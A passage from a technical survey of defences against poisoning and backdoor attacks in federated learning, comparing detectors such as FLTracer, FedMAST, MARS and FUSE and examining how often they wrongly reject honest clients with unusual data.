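*FLTracer* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) combines comparisons between clients with a test of each client's history. Three checks use only the current round, and examine the signs of the update's entries, the rank of each entry among the clients, and the classifier's weights. For each check, the server reduces the data to one number per client and rejects clients whose number lies too many median absolute deviations from the median.

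The fourth check is for backdoors. Many image networks consist largely of small filters called kernels. For each kernel, the server calculates a score for how far a client's version lies from the other clients' versions. The scores for one layer form a vector a, and the median of these vectors over all clients is m. The client's task similarity in that layer is the correlation between the two:

TSim = Σ(aⱼ − ā)(mⱼ − m̄) / (‖a − ā‖·‖m − m̄‖).

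A client that learns a backdoor as well as the ordinary task tends to have lower similarity, especially in the deeper layers. But Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in some honest clients with very unusual data. Low similarity therefore usually only makes a client a candidate for rejection, although a value near −1 is enough to reject it immediately.

The server then averages the candidate's kernel scores over a few earlier rounds and calculates the domain distance, which is the mean difference between the current scores and that average. An honest client with unusual data should have low task similarity but a stable domain distance. If a client was honest and then starts to plant a backdoor, its domain distance should jump.

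To decide what counts as a jump, the server predicts the domain distance with a model based on the Kalman filter, a method for tracking a changing quantity. The prediction depends on the client's previous distances, the shared model and a term for the client's data, which the server updates each round to allow for gradual drift. The server rejects the candidate if the actual distances exceed the predicted ones in certain ways, for example if the excess grows with depth.

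A client's past scores are an imperfect baseline here, because each kernel score depends on the other clients in the round. In the tests, the server usually picked 10 of 100 clients, so an honest client's scores could change just because different clients were picked with it. The domain distance also averages signed differences, so it stays at zero if half of the scores rise by 0.2 and the other half fall by 0.2.

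The prediction model has many parameters too. For a network with 17 convolutional layers, the published formulas contain three 17 × 17 matrices, or 867 entries, for each client. The server fits them to three rounds of data, which supply only about 150 numbers. Many different settings would fit those rounds equally well but could give different predictions for the next round.

### FLTracer under label skew

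The method still performed well in its own tests. The table compares its results with FLAME's for a simple backdoor on CIFAR-10 at four levels of label skew.

| Client data | FLTracer: attackers caught | FLTracer: honest rejected | FLAME: attackers caught | FLAME: honest rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One class per client | 94% | 7.7% | 20% | 32.4% |
| α = 0.5 | 100% | 2.3% | 67% | 31.1% |
| α = 5 | 100% | 0% | 68% | 26.2% |
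| Identical distributions | 100% | 0% | 96% | 26.6% |

The 2.3% comes from two other tables in the paper. The table on skew gives 0.2% for the same test, apparently because it swaps FLTracer's figure with a competitor's.

With heterogeneous data and no attackers, FLTracer rejected 8% of honest clients per round, compared with an average of less than 3% under attack. The 8% figure is more relevant to a system where attacks are rare. But a rejected client can take part again in later rounds, so wrongly rejecting one does less harm than it does with FLDetector.

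Zhang and colleagues also tested the system without the domain test, which shows how much the client's history contributes. The domain test cut the false positive rate from 14.7% to 6.8% under a backdoor attack that balances the ordinary task against the hidden one, but raised it from 0.8% to 2.3% under the simple backdoor. The system caught nearly all attackers in every case. Comparing clients with their past can thus protect honest outliers, but it did so under only one of these two attacks.

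In one experiment with drifting data, clients learned to recognise objects in pictures taken from cars, first by day, then also at dusk, and finally at night. Attackers started planting a backdoor when the dusk pictures arrived. FLTracer blocked the backdoor and kept the model about as accurate as without an attack. However, all clients' data changed at the same time and in a similar way, so the experiment did not test an honest client whose data changes alone and abruptly, such as a hospital that replaces its scanner. Zhang and colleagues accept that the method will reject such clients.

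### Simpler records of the past

Tabassum and Wu (2026), in *STAR-FL*, replace the curvature estimate with a moving average. After each round, the server updates a record R for the client:

R = β·(previous R) + (1 − β)·(current update).

It then calculates the cosine between R and the current update. A low cosine means the client has changed direction. The server groups clients by this cosine and treats the smaller group as suspicious. In a second test, the server looks at the final layer and treats the group with the most similar updates as suspicious, on the theory that attackers share a goal.

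As published, the formula adds the current update to the record R before comparing the two, so an attacker can influence the record its update is compared with. Suppose β is 0.9 and the previous record is (1, 0). An attacker who sends (0, 1) changes the record to (0.9, 0.1), and the cosine is only 0.11. If it sends (0, 10), the record becomes (0.9, 1) and the cosine rises to 0.74, so the larger attack looks more consistent with the client's past. Comparing the update with the previous record would avoid this problem.

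How the server combines the two tests is also unclear. In the text, the server removes clients that both tests flag, but in the algorithm it keeps only clients that pass both. The second rule would reject many more honest clients. After filtering, the server reverses the step for any parameter where too few clients agree on the sign.

In the main experiments, attackers poisoned their data only every third round, which creates the very inconsistency that the history test looks for. With 30% malicious clients, the attack success rate rose with skew:

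| Client data | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Identical distributions | 3.6% | 4.1% |
| α = 1 | 9.1% | 10.6% |
| α = 0.5 | 20.1% | 13.0% |

In a separate test with identically distributed client data, attackers poisoned every round, added noise and used several triggers. Attack success stayed below 5%, but the history test may have contributed little to this. With 10% malicious clients on Fashion-MNIST, the sign rule alone reduced attack success to 1.3%, compared with 2.3% for the full system. On CIFAR-10, the full system did slightly better, at 3.2% compared with 4.7% for the sign rule alone. Tabassum and Wu do not report false positive rates.

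Bhaskar, Minimol B and Binu V P (2026), in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, track a single number per client, the training loss ℓ that the client reports. The server calculates the relative change between rounds:

|ℓ(t) − ℓ(t − 1)| / ℓ(t − 1).

A very large change counts as a sign of poisoning. A very small one suggests that the client isn't really training, unless its loss is already low. The server gives a suspicious client less weight for several rounds but doesn't exclude it.

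Dividing by the previous loss removes stable differences in how hard clients' data are to learn. If one client's loss falls from 2.0 to 1.8 and another's from 0.5 to 0.45, both have fallen by 10%. But if an honest client has many wrong labels, its loss may stop falling while still high, and the server would then treat the client as idle.

The more serious weakness is that clients supply the evidence themselves. A malicious client can send a harmful update and report a loss that falls by 10% each round. The experiment didn't include such a client. It used MNIST with five clients, one of which reported false losses. Final accuracy was 84% with the method and 41% with plain averaging. Plain averaging doesn't use reported losses, so false reports alone can't explain the 41%. The attacker presumably also sent harmful updates, but the paper doesn't describe them.

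### Clients without a useful past

All of these methods need repeated updates from the same client. In FLDetector's tests, every client took part in every round, and detection started in round 50. Such regular participation is realistic for a dozen hospitals but not for phones. If a server picks 100 of 100,000 phones at random in each of 1,000 rounds, a phone takes part once on average, and only about 8% take part three or more times. FLTracer would have too little data on the rest to fit its prediction model. Any other detector that relies on a client's record, as FedMAST partly does, would also lack data.

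Long gaps between a client's appearances cause a related problem. FLDetector predicts a client's update over one small step of the shared model. If the client returns after 100 rounds, the model has moved much farther, so errors in the curvature estimate matter more. The client's data have also had more time to change.

If the server trusts newcomers, an attacker can also escape its record by leaving and returning under a new identity. Distrusting newcomers reduces the influence of honest ones, some of whom may hold data that no one else has. Stable identities therefore need an outside guarantee, such as contracts between hospitals.

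Attackers who are present from the first round can make malicious updates part of their normal record. When Zhang and colleagues tested this against FLTracer, the attack success rate was only 14%, partly because backdoors are hard to plant while the shared model is still inaccurate. A history test can therefore at least push attackers into a less effective strategy. But to stop this attack, the server rejected every candidate that the task test flagged, without checking its history. This removes the protection that the history test was meant to give honest clients with unusual data.

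### Comparing how models group the same inputs

A server that can't rely on a client's past can test the submitted model. *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the server runs every client's model on the same clean examples, 100 per class. For each pair of examples, it calculates the cosine distance between the model's two output vectors. With ten classes, this gives a 1,000 × 1,000 table of distances that shows which examples produce similar outputs. The distance between two clients is one minus the correlation between their tables.

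Many harmless differences between models don't affect this measure. If one model's distances are all twice as large as another's, the correlation is still 1. The two models can have different architectures, because the server never compares their parameters.

The server finds outliers by calculating a local outlier factor for each client, which compares the density of clients around it with the density around its neighbours. The factor is close to 1 for clients in a dense group and higher for isolated ones. The server removes clients with a factor above 1.5 and recalculates, since removing one attacker can expose another. If the remaining clients are still far apart, it lowers the threshold. The distance that triggers this step comes from early rounds, which Zhang and colleagues assume were free of attacks.

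The tests covered three image datasets and two text datasets, with ten clients, of which up to four were malicious. With label skew (α = 0.9), the average false positive rate was 1.6% and the average miss rate was 0.6%. These rates rest on only about 120 classifications of honest clients per dataset, and the skew is mild. In one test on Fashion-MNIST with a logo as the trigger, the method stopped the backdoor, but accuracy was 81.7%, five percentage points lower than with plain averaging.

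The clean examples don't contain the trigger, so the server can only detect how backdoor training changes the model's response to ordinary inputs. In the image tests, attackers trained for ten epochs per round and honest clients for five, so some of the difference between them may reflect longer training. In the text tests, all clients trained for one epoch and the method still made no errors under skew, so longer training can't be the whole explanation.

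Strong label skew could produce similar side effects in honest clients. After several epochs on images of cats only, a model may classify almost everything as a cat, and its outputs for the other classes may move closer together. At α = 0.9 most clients have examples of most classes, so the tests provide little evidence about this case.

Some attacks don't change the measure. Suppose a model outputs (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for threes and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) for eights. If an attacker swaps the first two outputs, the model classifies threes as eights and eights as threes, but the distance between the two vectors stays the same. An attacker could reorder all the classes this way and still have the same table as an honest client. The label-flipping test relabelled ones as sevens but not sevens as ones, which merges the two classes and changes the distances. The server could catch reordering by checking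 accuracy on its labelled examples, but the published method doesn't do this.

An activation-pattern measure from May 2026 is similarly limited because it detects clients whose models respond atypically, and these clients are not necessarily malicious.

### Estimating backdoors from the weights

In *MARS*, Wan, Ning and colleagues (2025) look for a measure more closely related to backdoors than an update's length or direction. They first show how well 3DFed, an advanced attack, can hide from ordinary comparisons. Among 20 clients, the cosine similarity between two malicious updates was about −0.08, while honest pairs ranged from −0.54 to 0.77. The malicious updates were neither unusually similar to each other nor unusually different from the rest.

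The proposed measure, backdoor energy, is the average change in a neuron's output when someone adds the trigger to an input:

energy = average of ‖F(x) − F(x with trigger)‖,

where F(x) is the neuron's output for input x. The server knows neither the trigger nor the clients' data, so it can't calculate this. Wan and colleagues prove an upper bound instead. It is the product of the neuron's own Lipschitz constant, the Lipschitz constants of all earlier layers, and the average size of the trigger. A Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. The last two factors are the same for all neurons in a layer, so the server keeps only the first, which depends on nothing but the weights.

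For a simple neuron with weights (3, 4), the constant is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The server keeps the top 5% of these values in each layer and joins them into one vector per client. It then groups clients with K-means, using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of values has to move to match another. This distance ignores the order of the values, so the vectors (1, 5) and (5, 1) are at distance zero, and two attackers look alike even if their backdoors use different neurons.

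This probe does not need clean data, client history or an honest majority. Wan and colleagues report that it stops advanced attacks, including 3DFed, and clearly outperforms existing defences.

But an upper bound can be high for harmless reasons. A neuron with large weights may respond strongly to whiskers and hardly at all to the trigger. Honest clients that train longer, use a higher learning rate or hold mostly one class may also have larger weights in some neurons. The factor for earlier layers can also differ between clients, so dropping it can distort the server's comparison of them, though it is harmless when comparing neurons within one model.

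An attacker can also lower a neuron's score without changing what the model does. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones unchanged. Suppose a neuron has incoming weights (3, 4) and an outgoing weight of 0.1 to a neuron in the next layer. If the attacker halves the incoming weights and doubles the outgoing one, the model computes the same function, but the first neuron's score falls from 5 to 2.5. If the receiving neuron's other weights have a combined length of 1, its score rises only from 1.005 to 1.02. The altered weights would fit less well with other clients' weights, so the backdoor might weaken when the server averages the models.

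### Planting a signal before training

The server can also prepare the test in advance by training the shared model to give chosen answers to some out-of-place images. It then sends the model to the clients and checks how much of this harmless marker remains after their training.

BackdoorIndicator, which Songze Li and Yanbo Dai proposed in 2024, uses the fact that a new backdoor can help preserve an older one with the same target label. The server's marker works like a backdoor because its images are unlike the clients' ordinary data. Honest training tends to erase the marker, while backdoor training tends to preserve it, so the server flags clients as suspicious if their models still give the chosen answers for the marker images. This doesn't require knowing the trigger or the target label.

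Label skew can mislead this test. A model has to assign even a strange image to some class. After training on a dataset that is 90% cats, it may label most strange images as cats. If "cat" is the marker's label, the marker appears to have survived even though the client is honest.

Coward (2025) was designed to avoid this bias by reversing the test. The Coward paper reports that planting a second, different backdoor can strongly suppress an earlier one. The server therefore plants a marker that a client's backdoor is meant to suppress, and it suspects clients whose models have lost the marker. An honest client whose model labels most strange images as cats is then less likely to look malicious.

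The results of both tests should still depend on how much a client trains. An honest client with little data may take only a few steps and leave the marker intact, which BackdoorIndicator would count against it. An honest client that trains for many steps may erase the marker, which Coward would count against it. Neither test needs a record of the client's past updates, so both can work with phones that take part only once. But both target backdoors, and a client that flips the sign of its update may not affect the marker in the expected way.

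A detector from November 2026 uses unlearning, which makes a trained model forget something it has learned. Models from honest clients with different data have learned different things, so they may also respond differently to unlearning. The detector has to distinguish this difference from the effect of an attack.

### Data, identities and individual updates

The methods differ in what they require of the server.

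| Method | Clean data on the server | Repeated contact with the same clients |
|---|---|---|
| FLDetector | No | Yes, ten rounds for a full score |
| FLTracer | No | Yes, for the history test |
| STAR-FL | No | Yes |
| Loss trends | No | Yes, at least two rounds |
| Representational dissimilarity | Yes, examples of every class | No, but early rounds must be free of attacks |
| MARS | No | No |
| BackdoorIndicator and Coward | Out-of-place images for the marker | No |

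Clean data may be the hardest requirement to meet in medicine. If a hospital joins because it is the only one that treats a certain disease, the server probably has no examples of that disease and can't test what the hospital's model has learned about it.

Every method in the table except loss trends also needs each client's individual update or model, which secure aggregation hides. Detection from loss trends needs only one number per client, but the server must then give suspicious clients less weight, which is difficult if it receives only the sum of all updates. Bhaskar and colleagues leave combining loss trends with secure aggregation to future work.

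## Whether the statistics hold still across honest clients

Supporters and sceptics of detection agree that a useful statistic must behave almost identically for all honest clients, but they disagree about whether any known statistic does. The usual evidence is a false positive rate averaged over clients, which can look low even if the statistic is stable for 95 of 100 honest clients and nearly always too high for the other five. A test of invariance therefore has to show which honest clients the server rejects as well as how many.

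### Small shifts and repeated rejections

Suppose a statistic is normally distributed for every honest client, with the same standard deviation for all of them, and the server rejects values more than three standard deviations above the typical client's mean. The table shows what happens to honest clients whose mean is higher than the typical client's. The last column assumes the noise is independent between rounds.

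| Client's mean above the typical one, in standard deviations | Total variation distance from a typical client | Chance of rejection per round | Chance of at least one rejection in 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.13% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.6% | 12% |
| 1 | 0.38 | 2.3% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.68 | 16% | 97% |
| 3 | 0.87 | 50% | almost 100% |

A client two standard deviations above the norm faces the 16% risk every round, because the shift comes from its data or equipment and doesn't average out. If five of 100 honest clients are like this and the rest are typical, the overall false positive rate is only 0.9%, but those five account for 86% of the false positives. A server that permanently removes the clients it flags, as FLDetector's does, would eventually remove nearly all five.

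### How FedMAST combines its evidence

FedMAST, the backdoor detector by Subramanian and colleagues, is a good test case because it uses many kinds of statistics at once and its developers examined who was wrongly rejected. In each round, the server does the following:

1. **Round score.** It computes 22 features of each update and rescales each to z = (x − median) / (1.4826·MAD), where the median and MAD are taken over the round's clients. The features form five families: size and distance, direction, the distribution of the change across layers, the shape of the values and their spectrum, and consistency between layers. The server averages the two largest |z| in each family and keeps the highest of the five averages.
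2. **Pair score.** It combines four pairs of features as √(z₁² + z₂²) and keeps the largest result. One pair joins the update's cosine with the round's average to the spectral entropy of the final layer. An attacker who makes one feature look normal may disturb its partner.
3. **History score.** It compares the z values with their median and MAD among previously accepted updates, then combines them as in the round score.
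4. **Spectral drift.** For three of the network's deeper stages, it measures spectral entropy and the largest singular value's share of the total. It rescales these and computes s = (mean z of the entropies) − (mean z of the shares). A running score for each client, D = 0.7·(previous D) + 0.3·s, preserves the direction of the change.
5. **Decision.** It flags a client if at least two of the first three scores exceed their thresholds, which lie about three scaled MADs above the median score. It also flags a client that has appeared at least five times if D exceeds both 0.5 and the 85th percentile among such clients.

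The server also checks the clients as a group. If they split clearly into two clusters, it favors the one closer to the historical record. If the accepted clients match that record less closely than the rejected ones, it repeats the selection. It averages the accepted updates in rounds it considers reliable and takes their coordinate-wise median in suspicious ones.

The vote gives limited protection to honest clients that are unusual in the same way every round. Such a client can fail all three voting scores, because all three use the same z values and the history score compares the client with everyone's accepted updates rather than its own.

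The scores did tend to agree when Subramanian and colleagues measured how often each one exceeded its threshold for malicious updates:

| Attack | How it hides | Round | Pair | History | Spectral drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrain and Scale | Stays close to the shared model | 86.5% | 90.5% | 85.5% | 64.5% |
| Neurotoxin | Avoids parameters that honest clients change most | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 74.5% |
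| BC-Layers | Poisons only the layers the backdoor needs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 28.0% |
| LGA | Aligns each layer with honest updates | 1.7% | 1.1% | 1.8% | 89.0% |
| Distributed backdoor | Splits the trigger among four clients | 95.6% | 77.9% | 95.4% | 34.6% |
| 3DFed | Adds noise and decoy models | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Only spectral drift caught LGA reliably. Without it, the server rejected 29.6% of LGA's updates instead of 99.7%, and the attack success rate rose from 1.2% to 24.1%. The drift score missed 3DFed completely. It responds only to updates with flatter spectra than the others, so an attack that concentrates the spectrum would lower the score.

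### How many honest updates the server rejects

The main tests used CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten per round, for 200 rounds at α = 0.9. The server started with a record of 50 attack-free rounds. FedMAST kept the average attack success rate over the last 100 rounds between 0.9% and 2.6%, with accuracy of 94% to 96%. Some of that protection came from limiting clients' influence, because the server used the median in 56% to 100% of the rounds with attackers.

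The next table gives the share of honest updates rejected and then the share of malicious updates accepted. Subramanian and colleagues compared each competing method only on selected attacks.

| Attack | MultiKrum | AlignIns | FLAME | FedMAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrain and Scale | – | – | – | 16.3% / 3.5% |
| Neurotoxin | – | – | – | 10.4% / 0% |
| BC-Layers | 50.8% / 57.0% | – | – | 15.4% / 0% |
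| LGA | – | 65.2% / 53.8% | 26.2% / 50.3% | 23.8% / 7.7% |
| Distributed backdoor | – | 54.0% / 18.9% | 18.1% / 15.8% | 4.2% / 0% |
| 3DFed | – | 51.8% / 28.1% | 19.2% / 20.3% | 9.8% / 0% |

FedMAST had the lowest false positive rate in every comparison. AlignIns, which compares the directions and signs of updates, accepted 54% of LGA's malicious updates but only 35% of honest ones.

MultiKrum's rate of rejecting honest clients is weak evidence about its distance measure, because the server was set to keep exactly five of ten updates. With one attacker per round, the server had to reject four or five of the nine honest clients, or between 44% and 56%.

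FLAME may behave almost as if it had a quota when data are very skewed. Li and Dai tested it in *BackdoorIndicator* on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.2, with one attacker who varied the learning rate used to train the backdoor.

| Attacker's learning rate | Honest updates rejected | Attackers caught | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 44% | 0% | 83% |
| 0.025 | 44% | 2% | 88% |
| 0.04 | 40% | 39% | 91% |
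| 0.055 | 34% | 100% | 13% |

These figures are consistent with the server rejecting four of the ten updates in nearly every round. If it missed the attacker, all four rejected clients would be honest, or 44% of the nine honest clients. If it caught the attacker, three would be honest, or 33%. FLAME accepts a group only if it contains a majority, so the smallest group it can keep is six of ten. The honest updates were apparently so spread out that FLAME rarely found a larger group.

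Some of the detectors described earlier have much lower published rates, and FLDetector's error-free results on FEMNIST are good evidence for the supporters' view. But a detector with a low average rate can still reject a few honest clients often. If five of 100 clients account for all the errors behind an average rate of 2%, the server rejects those five 40% of the time.

### The same few clients

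Across the six attacks, five client datasets supplied 6.5% of honest updates but 33.2% of those FedMAST wrongly rejected. The server rejected 69.2% of the updates from these five, compared with 13.5% for honest clients overall and just under 10% for the other honest clients. The five therefore had about a third as much influence on the model as a typical honest client.

In further LGA tests at α = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the false positive rate was between 24% and 29%, but the five clients rejected most often in each run had rates between 82% and 93%. Chance alone can't explain these figures, even though picking the worst clients after the fact exaggerates the differences between them. If every client had the same 27% risk of being wrongly rejected and appeared 20 times, the worst five of 100 would typically have a rate slightly below 50%.

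Label skew does not seem to explain why the server rejects some clients' updates more often than others. In one run at α = 0.3, it rejected 83% of the updates from five clients and 19% of those from the other clients. Subramanian and colleagues found that these five had slightly more balanced labels than average. Their most common class made up 43.3% of their data, compared with 45.9% for all clients, and their label entropy was 0.646, compared with 0.620. These measures show how uneven a client's labels are but not which classes it holds, so an unusual combination of classes could still matter.

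Differences in training are another possible cause. Honest clients used learning rates from 0.003 to 0.005 and trained for one to three epochs, so with equal amounts of data one client could do five times as much training as another. Some clients would always send larger updates if each kept its settings throughout, whereas drawing new settings every round should have spread the resulting errors more evenly across clients. The paper doesn't specify which happened. The clients may also have had different amounts of data.

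Tracking clients over time can make this problem worse. FedMAST's running score reduces independent noise to about 42% in the long run but leaves a client's constant offset unchanged. An honest client whose single-round score is consistently one standard deviation above the norm therefore ends up 2.4 standard deviations above it in the running score. The percentile rule adds to the risk because about 15% of eligible clients always lie above the 85th percentile, even if all are honest, though the minimum of 0.5 protects some of them. Spectral drift can't fully explain the false positives, because removing it in the LGA test barely changed their rate, which was 25% without drift and 23% with it.

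Subramanian and colleagues suggest calibrating the detector for each client. An honest client two standard deviations above the norm in the earlier table would then have the usual 0.13% risk of being wrongly flagged. But if a client had attacked from the start, the detector could treat its malicious updates as normal too.

### More false alarms when nobody attacks

The false positive rate in the distributed backdoor test was only 4.2% overall, but it was much higher in rounds without attackers. The published percentages fit a run with 25 attack-free rounds followed by 175 with four attackers each. That makes 1,300 honest updates, of which the server rejected 55. It rejected honest clients in only two of the attack rounds, which accounts for at most 12 of those rejections. At least 43 of the 250 updates from the attack-free rounds were therefore rejected, a false positive rate of 17% to 21%,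 compared with about 1% at most under attack.

A likely reason is that attackers increase the spread the server uses to judge every client. Suppose ten honest clients have the values 1 through 9 and 20 on some feature. The median is 5.5 and the MAD is 2.5, so the client at 20 has a z value of 3.9, above a threshold of 3. If the round instead has six honest clients at 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 20, and four attackers at 100, the median rises to 14.5 and the MAD to 12.5. The client at 20 now has a z value of only 0.3, while the attackers are still above the threshold at 4.6.

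The attack-free rounds also came first, so the stage of training may have contributed. But FLTracer rejected more honest clients when there were no attackers than when there were. False positive rates measured under constant attack may be far lower than the rates in a deployment where attacks are rare.

### What happens to clients with rare data

FedMAST's tests may not cover honest clients that are unusual because they hold information the others lack, since the five clients tested may not have held any such information.

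*Attack of the Tails* (2020) tests this case directly, using photographs of Southwest Airlines planes that ten honest clients labelled correctly and one attacker labelled as trucks. Krum never selected an update from any of the eleven. Multi-Krum sometimes did, but only when several of the honest clients appeared in the same round. The rules stopped the attacker by excluding everyone with those pictures, including the honest clients whose data could have corrected the backdoor.

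In a second test, 90 clients had identically distributed CIFAR-10 data, and one honest client also had 588 correctly labelled pictures of planes from another airline. Krum kept rejecting that client's updates, and the shared model performed poorly on the extra pictures. Without a defence, the model performed better on them, but the attack also succeeded in adding the backdoor.

The conflict is sharpest when the system deliberately gives clients with high losses more influence. In q-fair federated learning, each client multiplies its update by its loss raised to the power q. With q = 1, a client with a loss of 2 sends an update four times as long as one with the same gradient and a loss of 0.5. *FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how several filters treat the 20% of honest updates with the highest losses, using four datasets and seven attacks. H-nobs, which filters updates by length,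 rejected 22% to 36% of these updates on average, and 92% under the worst attack on one dataset. It caught only 61% to 69% of the malicious updates.

BOBA, which fits each update to a mixture of classes, rejected at most 6% of the high-loss updates on average. But it caught only 14% to 37% of the malicious updates, so it kept honest clients partly because it rejected few updates overall. FUSE extends the mixture idea to updates of different sizes. The server uses 20 labelled examples per class to find the non-negative combination of class gradients that best fits each update. It rejects clients whose coefficients have an implausibly large sum, then those with the largest unexplained remainder, up to a fixed total.

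FUSE caught 86% to 99.8% of malicious updates and rejected 0% to 10% of the high-loss honest ones. The 10% comes from AG-News, where, judging by the averages, nearly all the errors occurred under one attack. Under that attack, the server rejected 68% of the high-loss honest updates, probably in the same test in which it caught no attackers. Checking for the right structure in an update can therefore protect disadvantaged clients much better than checking its length, though only against some attacks. These tests used mild label skew (α = 1), and the theory assumes that each class looks the same at every client.

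*Ditto* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2020) measured unfairness by how much accuracy varies between clients. The table gives mean accuracy without attackers, with the standard deviation across clients in brackets.

| Rule | FEMNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 80.4% (11 points) | 91.1% (8 points) |
| Coordinate-wise median | 73.3% (14 points) | 88.4% (9 points) |
| Krum | 71.7% (16 points) | 83.8% (13 points) |

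On FEMNIST, a client one standard deviation below the mean has an accuracy of about 69% with averaging and 56% with Krum. Multi-Krum showed no such drop in these runs, but the server was given the expected number of attackers, so it did not need to reject any clients when there were no attackers.

Giving unusual clients extra weight can also give attackers more influence. When a fifth of the FEMNIST clients trained on random labels, a method designed for fairness reached only 64% accuracy, compared with 77% for plain averaging. Li and colleagues propose that each client also train a personal model, with a penalty for moving away from the shared one. Without attackers, this raised accuracy to 83% and reduced the spread to 9 points. A client whose updates are rejected then depends less on the shared model, but other clients still don't learn from its data.

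*Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025), a critique of existing fairness methods, raises the same concern that federated learning in general may undervalue or exclude clients with rare or minority data, even when the model needs those data to generalise.

### Why accuracy may barely fall

Defenders of strict filters can argue that the shared model usually works about as well without the rejected updates. In the FedMAST run with five heavily rejected clients, accuracy was 95.7% before the attack and 95.3% in the final round. If other clients have similar data, losing some updates does the model little harm.

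But the experiment's design made this result almost inevitable. The experimenters divided one dataset among 100 clients, and each client's pictures of a class came from the same source as everyone else's. No client was likely to hold a kind of picture that the others lacked, so the experiment can't show what happens when one does. Even when such a client exists, the usual test set may not contain its kind of data. CIFAR-10 has no pictures from the two airlines in the earlier tests, so a model can misclassify all of those pictures without losing any accuracy on the standard test. If a rare disease makes up 1% of test cases, a model that never recognises it loses at most one percentage point of accuracy.

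*Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* (Tory, Ali and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how an overall score can hide failures on rare classes. A network-attack detector trained with the coordinate-wise median and strong privacy noise reached an overall F1 score of 0.74, which balances missed attacks against false alarms. However, it found only about half of the Shellcode attacks and one of the five worms. This is indirect evidence about rejection, because all clients had identically distributed data and privacy noise seems to have caused most of the loss. With weaker privacy, the detector found at least four of the five worms.

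On MNIST, Sun and colleagues kept the server's rejection limit at four clients while reducing attackers from four to zero. Accuracy stayed stable, but the share of honest clients' fairness-weighted influence that survived the filter fell from 84% to 61% in the worst case. With no attackers and ten honest clients, rejecting four at random would leave about 60%. This drop therefore seems to come from the fixed limit rather than from a bias against high-loss clients, which makes it easier to avoid.

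Al-Masri (2026), in *FedTether*, avoids fixed limits by reducing a client's weight only when its update is clearly unusual. The server measures the squared distance e from each update to the coordinate-wise median of all updates and computes

z = (e − median of e) / s,

where s is the scaled MAD or half the median of e, whichever is larger. A client keeps its full weight if z is at most 3. Above that, the server multiplies its weight by exp(−2(z − 3)), which leaves 14% at z = 4. Because s can't fall below half the median, a client is always safe if its distance is no more than about 1.6 times the typical one. If every client is within its limit, the result is exactly the same as plain averaging.

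In a CIFAR-10 test with strong skew (α = 0.3), three of ten clients used a mild form of the "A Little Is Enough" attack. Accuracy was 68% with both plain averaging and FedTether, 49% with the median, and 39% with Multi-Krum. So strict rules can also lower average accuracy. But the paper doesn't report the weights of honest clients, and a client that is always far from the rest would still lose most of its influence every round.

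### Measuring invariance directly

Measuring how often the server rejects each client in runs with no attack would largely settle whether a statistic is invariant in practice. The server should use the settings it would use in deployment, including any limit on the number of attackers, because a rule with that limit set to zero may accept every client. Dang and colleagues also recommend that researchers report differences between clients, though they don't propose this test.

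The runs need to be long to estimate each client's rejection rate precisely. If a client's true rate is 15%, the standard error is 8 percentage points after 20 appearances and 2.5 after 200. With ten of 100 clients per round, 200 appearances each would take about 2,000 rounds. If honest clients all have the same risk, their observed rates should vary only by about the standard error, and a group at 70% would stand out.

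Publishing the statistic's values as well as the server's decisions would show how far each client's mean lies from the others, whatever the threshold. Researchers could then check whether these distances vary with class mix, amount of data, length of training or differences in the inputs. Datasets with natural splits, such as FEMNIST, would be the most informative. Subramanian and colleagues tested FedMAST on FEMNIST and kept attack success at 0.14%, but they don't report how many of the honest clients' updates the server rejected.

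## Whether the published tests support the claims

Most of the evidence for detectors comes from simulations, in which researchers choose the clients' data, the number of attackers and the attacks. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 papers on defences, including detectors and robust aggregation rules. About half used identically distributed data, about 40% relied on simple attacks such as label or sign flipping, and only 4% measured results for individual clients. A defence that does well under these conditions may do worse when clients' data differ naturally, or when attackers know how it works.

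### How label skew changes the rankings

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested 17 defences against 15 attacks under the same conditions. In eight of the attacks, malicious clients manipulate their updates. The other seven start from poisoned data, mostly to plant backdoors. They trained a small network on MNIST and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, both with identically distributed data and with label skew (α = 0.5). Clients sent an update after either one local training step or several. With every defence and attack included, there were 2,040 combinations.

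The table shows average accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the eight attacks that manipulate updates. Three of the defences have not come up earlier in this report. FLTrust compares each update's direction with that of an update the server computes from its own clean data. DnC finds the direction in which updates spread most and drops the clients farthest out along it. Norm clipping shortens long updates without trying to detect attackers.

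| Defence | One step, identical data | One step, skewed data | Several steps, identical data | Several steps, skewed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 57.4% | 51.1% | 63.5% | 56.8% |
| FLTrust | 75.4% | 69.3% | 72.7% | 70.8% |
| DnC | 75.2% | 52.3% | 76.5% | 75.4% |
| FLAME | 74.6% | 51.7% | 75.3% | 68.0% |
| SignGuard | 71.8% | 44.5% | 73.4% | 72.8% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 71.4% | 61.0% | 71.7% | 71.0% |
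| Norm clipping | 65.8% | 63.5% | 64.9% | 67.6% |

When clients took one step, DnC, FLAME and SignGuard each lost more than 20 points under skew, and SignGuard ended up below plain averaging. Eight defences did worse than plain averaging under skew, compared with two on identically distributed data. Norm clipping rose from the middle of the ranking to second place, behind FLTrust. DnC's loss fits the earlier example with two honest groups, because under label skew the direction of greatest spread may separate honest clients that hold different classes.

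Attackers don't account for the whole drop. Without an attack, average accuracy across the defences also fell, from 74.7% to 63.0%.

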